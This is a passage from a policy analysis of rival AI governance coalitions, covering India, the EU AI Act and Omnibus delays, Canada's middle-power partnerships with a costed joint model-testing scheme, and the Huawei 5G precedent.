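India's pledge sounds stronger than it is. The addendum does not name any law that either country must pass, repeal or avoid. Nearly any government can claim that its rules advance innovation, as the European Commission does for the AI Act.

The US government dislikes restricting AI, but in June 2026 it ordered foreign access to Anthropic's newest models cut off. About two weeks later, Helberg told the coalition's summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". He also defended a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing the most advanced models, as The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reported. Nothing in India's rules restricts a model as drastically as the American order did.

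India raised the matter in Washington. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in its electronics ministry, came away understanding that the United States would not cut off access to a technology once it had provided it. "I think that was an assurance," he said, according to Patel (2026), in *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance*. The assurance was spoken, and Krishnan described it cautiously. Still, India was able to complain directly to the officials responsible, which may be the most useful benefit of membership so far.

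### The New Delhi Declaration

The summit's own text, the New Delhi Declaration, is separate from the two that India signed with the United States. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) reported on 21 February that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it. TV BRICS's *Representatives of 91 countries and international organisations sign AI Impact Summit declaration* gave a later total of 91. The United States, China and the EU all endorsed it, so its supporters include the leaders of both coalitions.

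The declaration sets out voluntary principles under seven headings, which the Indian hosts called chakras, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*. Its main theme is access. The signatories want poorer countries to afford the computing power, data and connections that AI requires. Some developers made separate commitments at the summit, including one to improve how they evaluate models in different languages. Kenya and Singapore have done similar work in the testing network.

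American support was new. The United States had refused to sign at the Paris summit a year earlier, where Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, as DW reported. In New Delhi the American delegation still rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* infers that Washington may accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation, and finds that adoption and development had replaced safety as the New Delhi summit's organising theme.

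Nidhi Singh, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, welcomed that shift because governments had treated development as something to deal with after safety. Her point is fair to countries where few people yet use AI in clinics or schools. But the declaration asks so little that its 91 endorsements don't show that any two governments agree on how to test a model. Investors also pledged about $200 billion at the summit, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), and that was probably the more important result for the hosts.

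### Why India stayed out of WAICO

India decided against joining the Chinese organisation before the American coalition existed, so pressure from other Pax Silica members can't explain the choice. In August 2025, officials told Indian reporters that they could accept friendly language about China's proposal in a regional declaration but would not commit India to membership, according to Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China's Global AI Body*.

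The Indian government has not explained in detail why it has not joined WAICO. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article, suggests that India had security concerns and worried about how its Western partners would see membership. There are other plausible reasons. Soldiers died in 2020 on India's unsettled border with China, and India refused to join China's Belt and Road programme, partly because one of its routes crosses territory that India claims from Pakistan. Pakistan is also a founding signatory of WAICO. India also wants to speak for poorer countries itself, which would be harder as a member of an organisation based in Shanghai.

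India's absence from WAICO stands out among the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies. Seven of the ten full members have signed the WAICO agreement: Brazil, Russia, China, South Africa, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Iran. India and the United Arab Emirates signed the Pax Silica Declaration instead, and Egypt is on neither list. The Week's columnist feared that India would carry less weight when it hosted the BRICS summit in September 2026.

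India has not avoided China altogether. At this year's summit of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, Prime Minister Narendra Modi signed a declaration condemning American and Israeli attacks on Iran, according to Chatham House's *The India–China reset will continue at the BRICS summit* (2026). At the BRICS summit, Modi warned against using technology and minerals as weapons, and Xi Jinping promoted an open-source AI community for the group. The BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *AI Cooperation*, which summarises an editorial in the Indian newspaper The Hindu, calls this a middle path between joining the protests against American AI companies and siding with them.

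India can still take part in Chinese-backed AI projects through BRICS, but it gives up a vote in WAICO's council. That vote could matter if the council ever writes test standards that India's neighbours adopt.

### India's own rules

India's main text on AI is the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which are voluntary. The electronics ministry released them in November 2025, although the Council on Foreign Relations' *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order* dates them to 2026. Their seven principles include trust, fairness, accountability and "innovation over restraint". The guidelines conclude that India does not need a separate AI law for now, because existing laws on computing, personal data and consumer protection already cover most harms. They also propose a group of ministries to coordinate policy and a national database of AI incidents.

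The guidelines give technical work to the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which the government announced in January 2025. The institute funds and connects universities and research bodies, with projects on detecting deepfakes, reducing bias and auditing algorithms. It has no large central laboratory. India does not belong to the international testing network, so its institute took no part in the joint exercises that Kenya's institute joined. The Indian institute also has no power to require developers to submit models for testing.

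When India promised the United States a pro-innovation approach, it was describing the policy it already had, in similar language. It has not since loosened any AI rule because of the pledge.

On 20 February 2026, the day India signed the pledge, stricter rules for online platforms took effect. The amendments, which the government had notified on 10 February, require platforms to label AI-generated images, audio and video, and to take down unlawful content within three hours of an official order instead of 36. The American companies that run the largest platforms in India had objected to parts of the earlier draft, so the timing suggests that the government did not read the pledge as a promise to spare them. India's older ties also still shape its language on governance. In July 2026 it adopted a joint statement on AI with Japan, also a Pax Silica member, in which the two reaffirmed the G20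 and OECD frameworks, according to The Week's *How India, Japan forged a new AI pact* (2026).

The pledge may later discourage an Indian government from proposing a law with duties for developers of advanced models, since American officials and Indian industry could both quote the addendum against it. This effect would be hard to observe, because no bill would appear.

### How the EU came to sign

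The European Union joined after months of argument among its member states. Sweden and Finland had signed on their own in the spring, which put pressure on the Commission to bring in the whole EU. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were in favour and wanted Europe to present a united front to Washington, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. France and several others wanted to know how the coalition would be run and whether it would limit European decisions on export controls and foreign investment.

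France was the bluntest critic. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reported that France regarded the initiative as an attempt to colonise Europe, though it denied that it alone had held up the talks. Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US 'Pax silica' initiative* (2026) reported that the member states' ambassadors approved joining without discussion on 3 June. The timing was awkward, because the Commission published measures to reduce dependence on foreign technology the same day. A Commission official signed in Washington on 23 June.

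The European Commission's official reason for signing the Pax Silica declaration was supply security. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the EU must ensure the security of its semiconductors (Adnkronos, *EU, 'Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today'*, 2026). In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the Commission also cites new opportunities for European business and presents international cooperation as a contribution to technological sovereignty.

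Some eastern member states cared most about the supply of American AI chips, according to Start Magazine. They had reason to, because the Biden administration's chip rule had put ten EU countries in the top tier and limited what the other seventeen, including Poland and the Baltic states, could buy.

But the Commission relied on an August 2025 trade deal between the EU and the United States, rather than on the coalition itself, to secure the chips. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* describes a statement to member states in which the Commission cited the deal and said it would ask Washington to confirm access free of any export restrictions. Under the deal, the EU is to buy at least 40 billion dollars' worth of American AI chips. SEMI Europe's *June EU Policy Brief* (2026) records that the member states gave the deal their final approval in the same month as the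 signature. As in the Emirates, the bilateral deal covers chips more directly than coalition membership does.

In the same statement, the Commission says that the Declaration is "not legally binding" and that cooperation is "without prejudice to the regulatory autonomy of the European Union". This reading followed written questions to Washington, but American officials have not necessarily endorsed it. It is also unclear whether the EU as a body signed the June statement on pro-growth regulation. The Declaration, which it certainly signed, has no passage on how governments should regulate AI.

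### What the AI Act asks of model developers

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, took effect on 2 August 2025 and cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must:

- write technical documentation and give it to regulators on request
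- give companies that build products on the model the information they need
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the material it used for training

Developers that release a model openly, with its weights and other details, are exempt from the first two duties. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", including openly released ones. The law presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce serious risks. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, and protect the model against theft.

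A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the French company Mistral signed it, and Meta refused. For a year the AI Office could only encourage compliance. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models itself and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These powers go well beyond anything in either coalition's texts, and they took effect six weeks after the EU joined Pax Silica.

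### What the EU delayed or eased

The EU's changes are in a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. It took effect on 27 July 2026, after negotiations between Parliament and the member states. It mostly concerns "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or assesses loan applications. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* sets out the dates.

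| Subject | Before | After | When the change was proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems that stand alone, e.g. for hiring | Duties from 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 | November 2025 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, e.g. medical devices | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 | November 2025 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content, for systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 | November 2025 |
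| Staff training in AI | Companies must ensure it | Governments and the Commission support it | November 2025 |
| AI in machinery | Most high-risk duties apply | Mainly the separate law on machinery applies | In the negotiations |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or of children | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 | In the negotiations |
| General-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Unchanged | No change proposed |

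Every delay dates from November 2025 or earlier, so none can be an effect of joining Pax Silica in June 2026. The last two changes came out of negotiations in 2026. Legislators formally adopted the text on 29 June, six days after the signature, but a text of this length needs weeks of legal checking between a political deal and a final vote, so the negotiations must have ended before the signature.

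The negotiators also made the proposal stricter in places. The Commission had wanted to end companies' duty to register systems that they themselves judged not to be high-risk, but Parliament and the member states kept the duty in a simpler form. They also restored a tighter limit on using sensitive personal data to look for bias. During the same months, the member states were discussing Pax Silica.

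A high-risk system lawfully on sale before the new date can stay on sale without meeting the duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. The delay therefore gives companies sixteen more months to release hiring software that may never have to comply. This is a loss for safety, although membership did not cause it.

### Who wanted the delay

The official reason was that the technical standards, due in 2025, were late. The AI Act sets broad requirements, and European standards bodies were supposed to turn them into procedures that companies could follow. Without those standards, companies could not easily show that they complied, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. This explains why the high-risk duties were delayed, since they depended on the standards, while the duties for general-purpose models could rely on the code of practice.

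It does not explain the lighter rules on training or paperwork, where worries about competitiveness had more influence. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had warned in a 2024 report for the Commission that complicated rules were holding back European technology companies. In September 2025 he called for pausing the high-risk stage of the AI Act.

European industry lobbied for much the same thing. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission publicly refused, but four months later it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems and leaving those for general-purpose models unchanged. Lobbying probably influenced the Commission, but only where missing standards gave it a respectable reason for delay.

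American pressure began well before Pax Silica. Vance attacked European digital rules in Paris on 11 February 2025. The same day, the Commission announced that it would drop a planned directive on liability for harm caused by AI. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, denied that the United States had influenced the decision and said the aim was to be competitive. The timing proves little, since the Commission must have begun drafting its work programme before the speech, but American complaints about European rules were already familiar by then.

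The details of the Omnibus are better evidence, and they point to European industry and the missing standards more than to Washington. They don't suggest that the coalition played a role. If Washington had been the main force, one would expect the Omnibus to ease the duties on general-purpose models first, because the largest developers are American. Those duties stayed, and the AI Office gained sole authority over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists this wider enforcement role among the main changes. The companies that gain most from the delay are banks, manufacturers and employers, many of them European. American developers do benefit from dealing with one regulator instead of 27, which weakens this evidence slightly.

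### Whether the EU can belong to both systems

Yurieva thinks the most likely outcome is "managed duality," in which the EU stays in Pax Silica and goes on regulating AI as before. The texts allow this, since a government can coordinate on minerals and chip factories without agreeing on how to test models. The EU's market is also large enough that American developers have preferred to comply, or at least to sign the code, rather than leave. The United States depends on the EU too, for chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and network equipment from Sweden's Ericsson and Finland's Nokia.

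European officials have acted accordingly since the signature. Two weeks after it, at the UN's dialogue on AI in Geneva, the Commission's Roberto Viola warned against a race to the bottom, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. He spoke for all EU member states, including those that had just joined the American coalition (EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026)). On 17 July, less than a month after Germany joined the coalition, France and Germany announced a partnership on AI safety and development (MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026)).

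Those who expect the AI Act to weaken point first to Europe's need for American chips. The Next Web describes critics who fear that the EU has tied itself to American technology and export controls in return for a place in a group that Washington leads. The Commission wants a promise of unrestricted access to chips, but it would not control whether that promise was kept. An American administration that disliked a fine on an American developer could hint that the promise depends on goodwill, without mentioning the Declaration. The June cut-off of Anthropic's models showed how quickly Washington can act.

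Companies have also learned from the Omnibus that a deadline in the AI Act can move. They will have a strong incentive to ask for another delay before December 2027, and they can now quote the June statement. According to Patel, Helberg said that month that "who builds first" would decide the future of AI, not who regulates first. Supporters of that view in European capitals would make the same argument without him.

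On balance, the optimists have the better case for now, mainly because chip access, trade and competitiveness would put the same pressure on the AI Act if the EU had stayed out. Membership adds a place to meet and some language that can be quoted. The proposed working group on pro-innovation policy could add more, but the EU did not sign the November text that mentions it.

The optimists' case is weakest on enforcement. The EU could soften the duties on general-purpose models without amending any rules if the AI Office asked few questions and imposed no fines, and for some time this would look the same as a patient regulator helping companies to comply. A public change to the rules would be easier to date. The Commission is not known to have proposed any relief for general-purpose models since it signed on 23 June 2026, and such a proposal would be the first change to the AI Act that membership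 could have influenced.

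## Canada: building a group of middle powers

Canada has joined neither coalition, and its prime minister, Mark Carney, has made the best-known case for a third course. He told the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026 that middle powers should act together. His government has signed texts on AI with Germany, Finland and several others. These promise cooperation on computing, research and safety, but hardly any include a specific sum of money. All these partners have signed the Pax Silica Declaration, so Canada is building its group largely out of members of the American coalition.

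### Still an observer

Canada attended the launch of Pax Silica in December 2025 as a guest, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. BowerGroupAsia's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies* called it an observer and said the reason was unclear. Lists from November 2026 still showed Canada as an observer. It was not among the ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration that month, as listed in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026), nor is it among the 37 states known to have signed the WAICO agreement. It is unclear whether Canada signed the AI Opportunity statement.

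The Pax Silica Declaration does not mention observers, so observer status gives Canada no defined rights or duties. Canada presumably hears about projects early and could sign later.

Canada has less to gain from signing than most. It was one of the eighteen allies that could buy advanced chips almost freely under the January 2025 rule, and exporters still don't need a licence to ship them there. Phenomenal World (2026) also attributes the Liberal Party's election victory in April 2025 largely to Canadians' revulsion at the Trump administration, which would make a signing ceremony in Washington awkward for Carney.

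### What Carney proposed

Carney described a "rupture" in the international order. He said countries could no longer pretend that economic integration benefited everyone when it had become "the source of your subordination" (New Statesman, 2026). On AI, he said Canada was working with like-minded democracies to avoid being "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud-computing companies, nearly all American or Chinese.

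He also argued that sovereignty must be "anchored in the ability to withstand pressure". Policy Options (2026), a Canadian magazine, compared this argument with his 2025 budget, which committed 115 billion Canadian dollars to infrastructure such as ports, pipelines and railways. The magazine found the argument convincing but limited, and thought the spending prepared Canada for only one part of the coming competition.

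### What the agreements commit

| Partner | Text | What it covers on AI | Money for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Memorandum, October 2025 | Collaboration on AI and emerging technologies | None known, but it is part of a trade deal worth 70 billion Canadian dollars |
| Australia and India | Technology partnership, November 2025 | Safe development and wide adoption | None known |
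| European Union | Memorandum, December 2025 | AI in industry and public services, large computing sites, advanced models | None known |
| Germany | Digital Alliance, December 2025, and declaration on AI, February 2026 | Secure computing, research, skills, possibly safety | None named |
| Finland | Joint statement, April 2026 | Exploring shared computing and models designed for safety | None named |

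Canada's agreement with Germany is the most developed. The two countries' digital ministers signed a declaration of intent in Munich on 14 February 2026 and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). The alliance is meant to help "trusted partners" build their own AI capacity and depend less on others. In June the two countries added a partnership on chip supply chains (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany strengthen industrial partnership to build resilient semiconductor supply chains*, 2026).

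The declaration on AI lists safety as a possible area of cooperation, according to the AI Governance Tracker, and the two sides agreed to name officials to write a work plan. The declaration also mentions LawZero, a Canadian nonprofit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design. It goes further on safety than the Pax Silica texts, but it is a list of subjects to discuss.

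Finland's commitments are weaker still. In the Government of Canada's *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026), ministers promise to explore Finland's participation in the alliance and work on advanced models that have safety as "a foundational design principle". The ministers met on 14 April, and Finland signed the Pax Silica Declaration two days later. Germany signed the declaration in June, four months after launching the alliance with Canada. Neither government seems to have seen a contradiction between the alliance and the declaration.

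Canada's smaller partnerships are less developed. AI Spectrum India reported that officials from Australia, Canada and India would meet in early 2026 to plan their work. A June 2025 agreement with Britain involved Canada's AI safety institute and Cohere, a Toronto company that develops language models. The ITU's *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists it among bilateral agreements on AI safety.

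Canada does not appear to have a comparable AI agreement with Japan, though Carney visited in March 2026. Both countries belong to a seven-member telecommunications coalition that also includes the United States. The coalition made the EU its first strategic partner in May, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the Global Coalition on Telecommunications welcome the European Union* (2026). In July, Canada became an observer in the fighter-jet programme that Japan runs with Britain and Italy. Observer status gives Canada inside information without committing it to buy, according to CFJC Today's *Canada 1st to get ‘observer’ status in multinational next-gen fighter jet program* (2026), while its order for American F-35s remains undecided. Canada has a similar position in Pax Silica.

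The larger sums are for defence or for spending at home. Canada is the first non-European country to join the EU's 150-billion-euro loan scheme for joint weapons purchases, according to The Deep Dive's *Canada Joins EU Defense Procurement Fund as First Non-European Partner*. Canada's 2024 budget set aside 2.4 billion Canadian dollars for AI, mostly for computing. Policy Options describes a 240-million-dollar federal deal with Cohere, which works with CoreWeave, a cloud company based in New Jersey. Even Canada's leading AI developer therefore depends partly on an American supplier.

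### Four strategies

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (February 2026) sets out four ways for a state to gain some control over AI without building everything itself.

The first option is for a state to specialise until others cannot do without it. ASML gives the Netherlands this position, because no other company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Specialising this way takes heavy investment and a correct guess about which parts of the supply chain will matter in the 2030s. A state can also lose what it has built, as Britain did when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, so Chatham House recommends screening foreign takeovers.

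A state can instead align with the United States or China in exchange for technology, security and lower costs. The Emirates did this from a strong position, offering capital and energy. The smaller partner may have to accept the larger one's standards and suffers if the larger one changes its priorities. Chatham House advises such states to get the terms in writing and to keep enough specialists at home to evaluate foreign systems. Keeping specialists is more useful for safety, because a government that cannot test the systems it buys has to rely on the supplier's claims.

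Sharing means pooling money, computing and purchasing power with similar states, as the EU does with its supercomputers. Chatham House thinks it works best where members face a common threat, trust each other and can enforce discipline. Sharing protects members from being isolated or coerced one at a time but will not give them the superpowers' scale.

In this scheme, hedging mainly means mixing suppliers. Japan, for example, uses Nvidia chips and American cloud services but develops its own Japanese-language models for government. A state that does this needs experts who can make the systems work together, and every country it buys from may become suspicious of it.

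Carney's stated policy is sharing, but in computing Canada is closer to alignment because its government and companies rely heavily on American chips and cloud services.

### The case for a group

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (September 2026) proposes "modular sovereignty," in which members would share the expensive parts of AI development, such as large training runs, computing sites and testing, while each kept control over how it used the results. The group would start with Europe, Japan and South Korea. Canada, whose government called for middle powers to work together, is listed only among the countries that could join later.

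Brookings would have the group concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and ports. Buyers in these sectors care who controls a system and which country's law applies, so a trusted supplier can win without being the cheapest. American companies are less entrenched there than in chatbots and cloud services, although China installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. The group would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, but the European and national funds now expected amount to tens of billions.

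Brookings proposes using government purchasing to address the shortage. EU public authorities spend about 2 trillion euros a year on goods, services and works. If members committed a fixed share of such spending to each other's suppliers, companies could borrow against the orders, as Airbus did with orders from its first customers. International procurement rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, but Brookings wants members to use the security exceptions.

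Liu (2026), of Cambridge's Bennett School, argues in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that a country that tries to build everything itself will fail. She proposes that small groups of countries form around products to which each member contributes a part. Her example is the light-based components used with advanced AI chips, for which French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies supply different pieces. The members would have roughly equal power over each other, which would discourage any of them from using it. She also suggests that members could have different rules if those rules give equivalent assurance.

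Liu's version is easier to start and involves less money. But her example relies on an American company, so such a group would reduce dependence on the United States without ending it.

### What the group could bargain with

ASML's machines are the middle powers' most obvious asset. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, make about half the silicon wafers used in advanced electronics, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. South Korea makes much of the fast memory that AI chips need. If these countries jointly refused to supply these products, they would badly hurt American companies, but they would also invite retaliation against countries that need American processors. American export controls already cover some equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. Brookings advises against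 using these positions as threats, and they are probably more useful as a reason for both sides to show restraint.

Canada's minerals give it less bargaining power than its geology suggests. Ottawa has signed critical minerals agreements with 21 partners since June 2025, but two analysts caution that "MoUs don't make mines" in an article summarised by the World Game Workshop's *Canada’s critical minerals diplomacy is moving fast*. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Building Canada’s Place in the New Critical Minerals Order* points to a bottleneck later in the supply chain. Refineries outside the dominant suppliers could handle about two-thirds of the rare earths that new mines are expected to produce by 2035, but planned magnet factories could use only a third of that output.

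Testing skill takes fewer resources to share, and the group already has much of it. Nine of the ten members of the testing network, including Canada, are middle powers or the EU.

The group is short of computing power and leading models. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China about 15 per cent and all other countries about 10 per cent, according to a UN panel's report that Brookings summarised in August. In 2025 American developers produced 59 notable models, Chinese developers 35 and South Korean developers eight. Even Noetra, the Japanese industrial project that Brookings would build the group around, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

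### A joint test before public purchase

The group's most promising asset for safety is its market. Members could agree that their ministries would buy a general-purpose AI model only after it passed a shared test, and that each member would accept results from any other member's institute. A developer would take part if its expected profit from those governments exceeded the cost of the test, including sales lost while it waited.

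A rough calculation shows how many countries this would take, assuming that other governments buy as much as the EU's do relative to the size of their economies. If one euro in every thousand is spent on AI models, and a leading developer wins a fifth of those sales and keeps a quarter of the revenue as profit, every trillion euros of public buying would be worth 50 million euros a year to that developer.

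| Members | Public buying a year, billion euros | Developer's profit at stake, million euros |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 200 | 10 |
| and Germany | 700 | 35 |
| and Japan | 1,100 | 55 |
| and Britain | 1,500 | 75 |
| and South Korea | 1,600 | 80 |
| and the rest of the EU | 3,200 | 160 |

Canada could demand the test alone if it cost the developer 5 million euros a year, but would need Germany and Japan if it cost 50 million. At 100 million, five countries would not be enough, and the rest of the EU would have to join. The least certain assumption is the share of spending that goes to AI. If it rose to one euro in a hundred, all the profits would be ten times larger and Canada alone could insist on an expensive test.

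Sharing one test matters as much as adding markets. On these assumptions, the Finnish government's business would be worth less than 2 million euros a year to the developer, so few developers would take a separate Finnish test. They would have no reason to refuse Finland's requirement if it accepted the result they already had from Canada or Germany.

Developers have accepted testing without any such condition. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the American government's testing centre evaluate models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done in 2024. This suggests that they find the burden of testing acceptable, though they have more reason to please Washington than Ottawa. Members would not need developers' consent to test open-weight models, since their institutes could download them.

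Canada could act without waiting for a new law. Its proposed AI act lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, but federal departments must already complete an impact assessment before they automate administrative decisions. A test that applied equally to American, Chinese and Canadian models would also be easier to defend under trade rules than the preferences Brookings proposes.

The calculation fails if Washington intervenes. In June 2026, Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its newest models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until Washington lifted the order. No purchasing rule would have restored access. Washington could also forbid a developer from giving foreign institutes the access they need to test its models thoroughly.

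### Why sceptics doubt it

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, ranks states' power in its Asia Power Index. The latest edition concludes that "the middle power moment remains largely rhetorical", with little sign of joint action that would reorder the region or displace the United States. *Making the “middle power moment” matter*, which the institute published in November 2026, responds that most middle powers are not trying to do either. In May, 17 countries agreed on principles for protecting undersea cables and pipelines without the United States or China. They will meet in January 2027 to decide what to do first. Agreeing on a test for AI purchases would be a similarly narrow task, so the index's conclusion is stronger evidence against Carney's larger ambitions than against such a test.

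Members' interests differ, and middle powers can coerce each other too. Liu notes that Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and that South Korea then built up its own suppliers. Brookings now proposes that the same two countries anchor the group. In *Ian Bremmer considers whether the countries most vulnerable to US or Chinese domination*, the political-risk consultant Ian Bremmer warns that a group that treats non-Western states as rule-takers will produce only empty alliances. He expects middle powers to cooperate more easily on trade than on AI, where they have little bargaining power and no common strategy.

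Dependence on American security is the harder problem. Bremmer points out that most middle powers still rely on the United States for intelligence, weapons development and coordinating troops. Washington could therefore use a different field to respond to an AI rule it dislikes. Canada, which shares its air defence with the United States and sent it about three-quarters of its exports in 2024, is more exposed than Japan or Germany. The draft letter on exclusive membership adds to the risk for Canada's partners, because Brookings reads its wording as broad enough to cover even a group that has nothing to do with Beijing.

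Some critics doubt Carney's commitment because of his record. The Imperial & Global Forum's *Mark Carney’s “rupture” of the international order is actually a transition* (2026) notes that he called the American seizure of Venezuela's president "welcome news". Policy Options (2026) objects to his AI memorandum with the Emirates, which is not a democracy. Such compromises are normal for a government with a powerful neighbour, but they give potential partners reason to wonder whether Canada would keep to a joint rule that Washington disliked.

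European institutions have also been slow. Gaia-X, a project for a shared European cloud, spent years on standards and pilots without producing a rival to the American companies. Brookings blames the lack of two things Airbus had, capital and someone responsible for a product. The EU's planned AI computing sites will not open until about mid-2028. A shared test needs far less money, but someone has to run it. Neither the alliance with Germany nor any of Canada's other agreements is known to have given an institute that job.

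## Three earlier contests: 5G equipment, modified crops and ship safety

Middle powers have faced rival rules for a technology before, and some of those contests have run long enough to produce results. The United States asked its partners to keep a Chinese company out of their 5G networks. The United States and the European Union promoted opposite ways of regulating genetically modified crops. In shipping, owners could choose which country's safety rules applied to them, and many chose lax ones until European ports began inspecting ships. Each time, many governments or companies followed a standard they had not written. Their reasons differed, and only some apply to AI.

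### The campaign against Huawei

Huawei was the largest maker of network equipment when operators began building 5G around 2019, and it often undercut its main rivals, Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland. American officials feared that Beijing could order the company to spy on foreign networks or disable them, which Huawei denied. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, warned that countries using Huawei's equipment risked losing American intelligence and military cooperation.

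In May 2019, officials from more than 30 countries, the EU and NATO met in Prague to discuss how to judge 5G suppliers, according to the White House, which endorsed the resulting Prague Proposals. The Government of the Czech Republic's *Prague 5G Security Conference announced series of recommendations* presents the proposals as a statement by the chairman, so no government had to sign them. SecurityWeek reported that they advised governments to consider the "overall risk of influence on a supplier by a third country", including how that country is governed.

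The Prague approach changed what a supplier had to prove. Since 2010, specialists at a centre in Banbury, which Huawei paid for and British intelligence supervised, had examined the company's code. They found serious engineering flaws but did not blame the Chinese state for them. Now even clean code might not have been enough, because governments were asking who could give the supplier orders.

In October 2019 EU member states jointly concluded that states and state-backed groups were the most serious threat to 5G. The Elcano Royal Institute takes this to mean Russia and, above all, China. The EU's 5G toolbox of January 2020 advised governments to rate each supplier's risk, keep high-risk suppliers out of the most sensitive parts of the network and avoid relying on one company. The toolbox was voluntary because national security is a matter for each member state.

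Governments applied it unevenly. Eleven of the 27 EU members passed legal limits on high-risk suppliers, according to Digital Watch's *EU nations divided over regulation of high-risk 5G telecom suppliers*. In early 2025, 17 had no full plan to reduce their dependence on Huawei and ZTE, a smaller Chinese supplier (Hartmann, 2025). Germany made a deal with its operators in 2024 that Rühlig (2025) considers largely symbolic. On 4 May 2026 the Commission again recommended keeping both companies out, and it is preparing binding rules, according to The Next Web's *Brussels reissues its Huawei warning, six years on* (2026). China has threatened to retaliate, and governments have reason to take the threat seriously because Ericsson lost sales in China after Sweden banned Huawei.

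### Britain's reversal

Britain first tried a compromise. In January 2020 it barred Huawei from the core of its 5G networks, which handles the most sensitive functions, and limited the company to 35 per cent of the rest. American threats to restrict intelligence sharing had not persuaded Britain to ban the company entirely.

In May the US Commerce Department changed its rules on chips. Until then a factory in Taiwan could usually make chips to Huawei's designs without asking Washington, but now it needed an American licence if it used American software or machines, as practically every advanced factory did. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to rebuild its equipment around other chips, and that the centre could no longer vouch for the result. On 14 July the government banned operators from buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year. According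 to VDC Research, operators had to remove the equipment from the core of their networks by the end of 2023 and have until the end of 2027 to remove the rest. It estimates the cost to one operator, BT, at about 612 million dollars.

The government faced other pressures. In March, 38 Conservative members of parliament had rebelled over Huawei, and in June China imposed a security law on Hong Kong. But the chip rule gave ministers a technical reason to abandon a decision they had defended six months earlier.

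### Malaysia's two networks

Malaysia, which also wants both American and Chinese AI chips, has ended up with one 5G network from each camp. In 2021 the government set up a state company, Digital Nasional Berhad, to build a single 5G network for all operators to share. Ericsson supplied it, according to Tomás's *U Mobile awards deals to Chinese vendors for new 5G network*.

In May 2023 Malaysia's government announced a second 5G network, and that September the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said the network would let Huawei take part more effectively and would balance Western with Eastern technology. U Mobile, which won the contract, chose Huawei and ZTE in April 2025, according to The Star's *U Mobile to partner with China's Huawei and ZTE for 5G network* (2025). SoyaCincau (2025) reported that they were the only companies to answer U Mobile's tender, although it had approached suppliers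 around the world. The network went live that August, with a target of covering 80 per cent of populated areas by late 2026, according to BTW Media.

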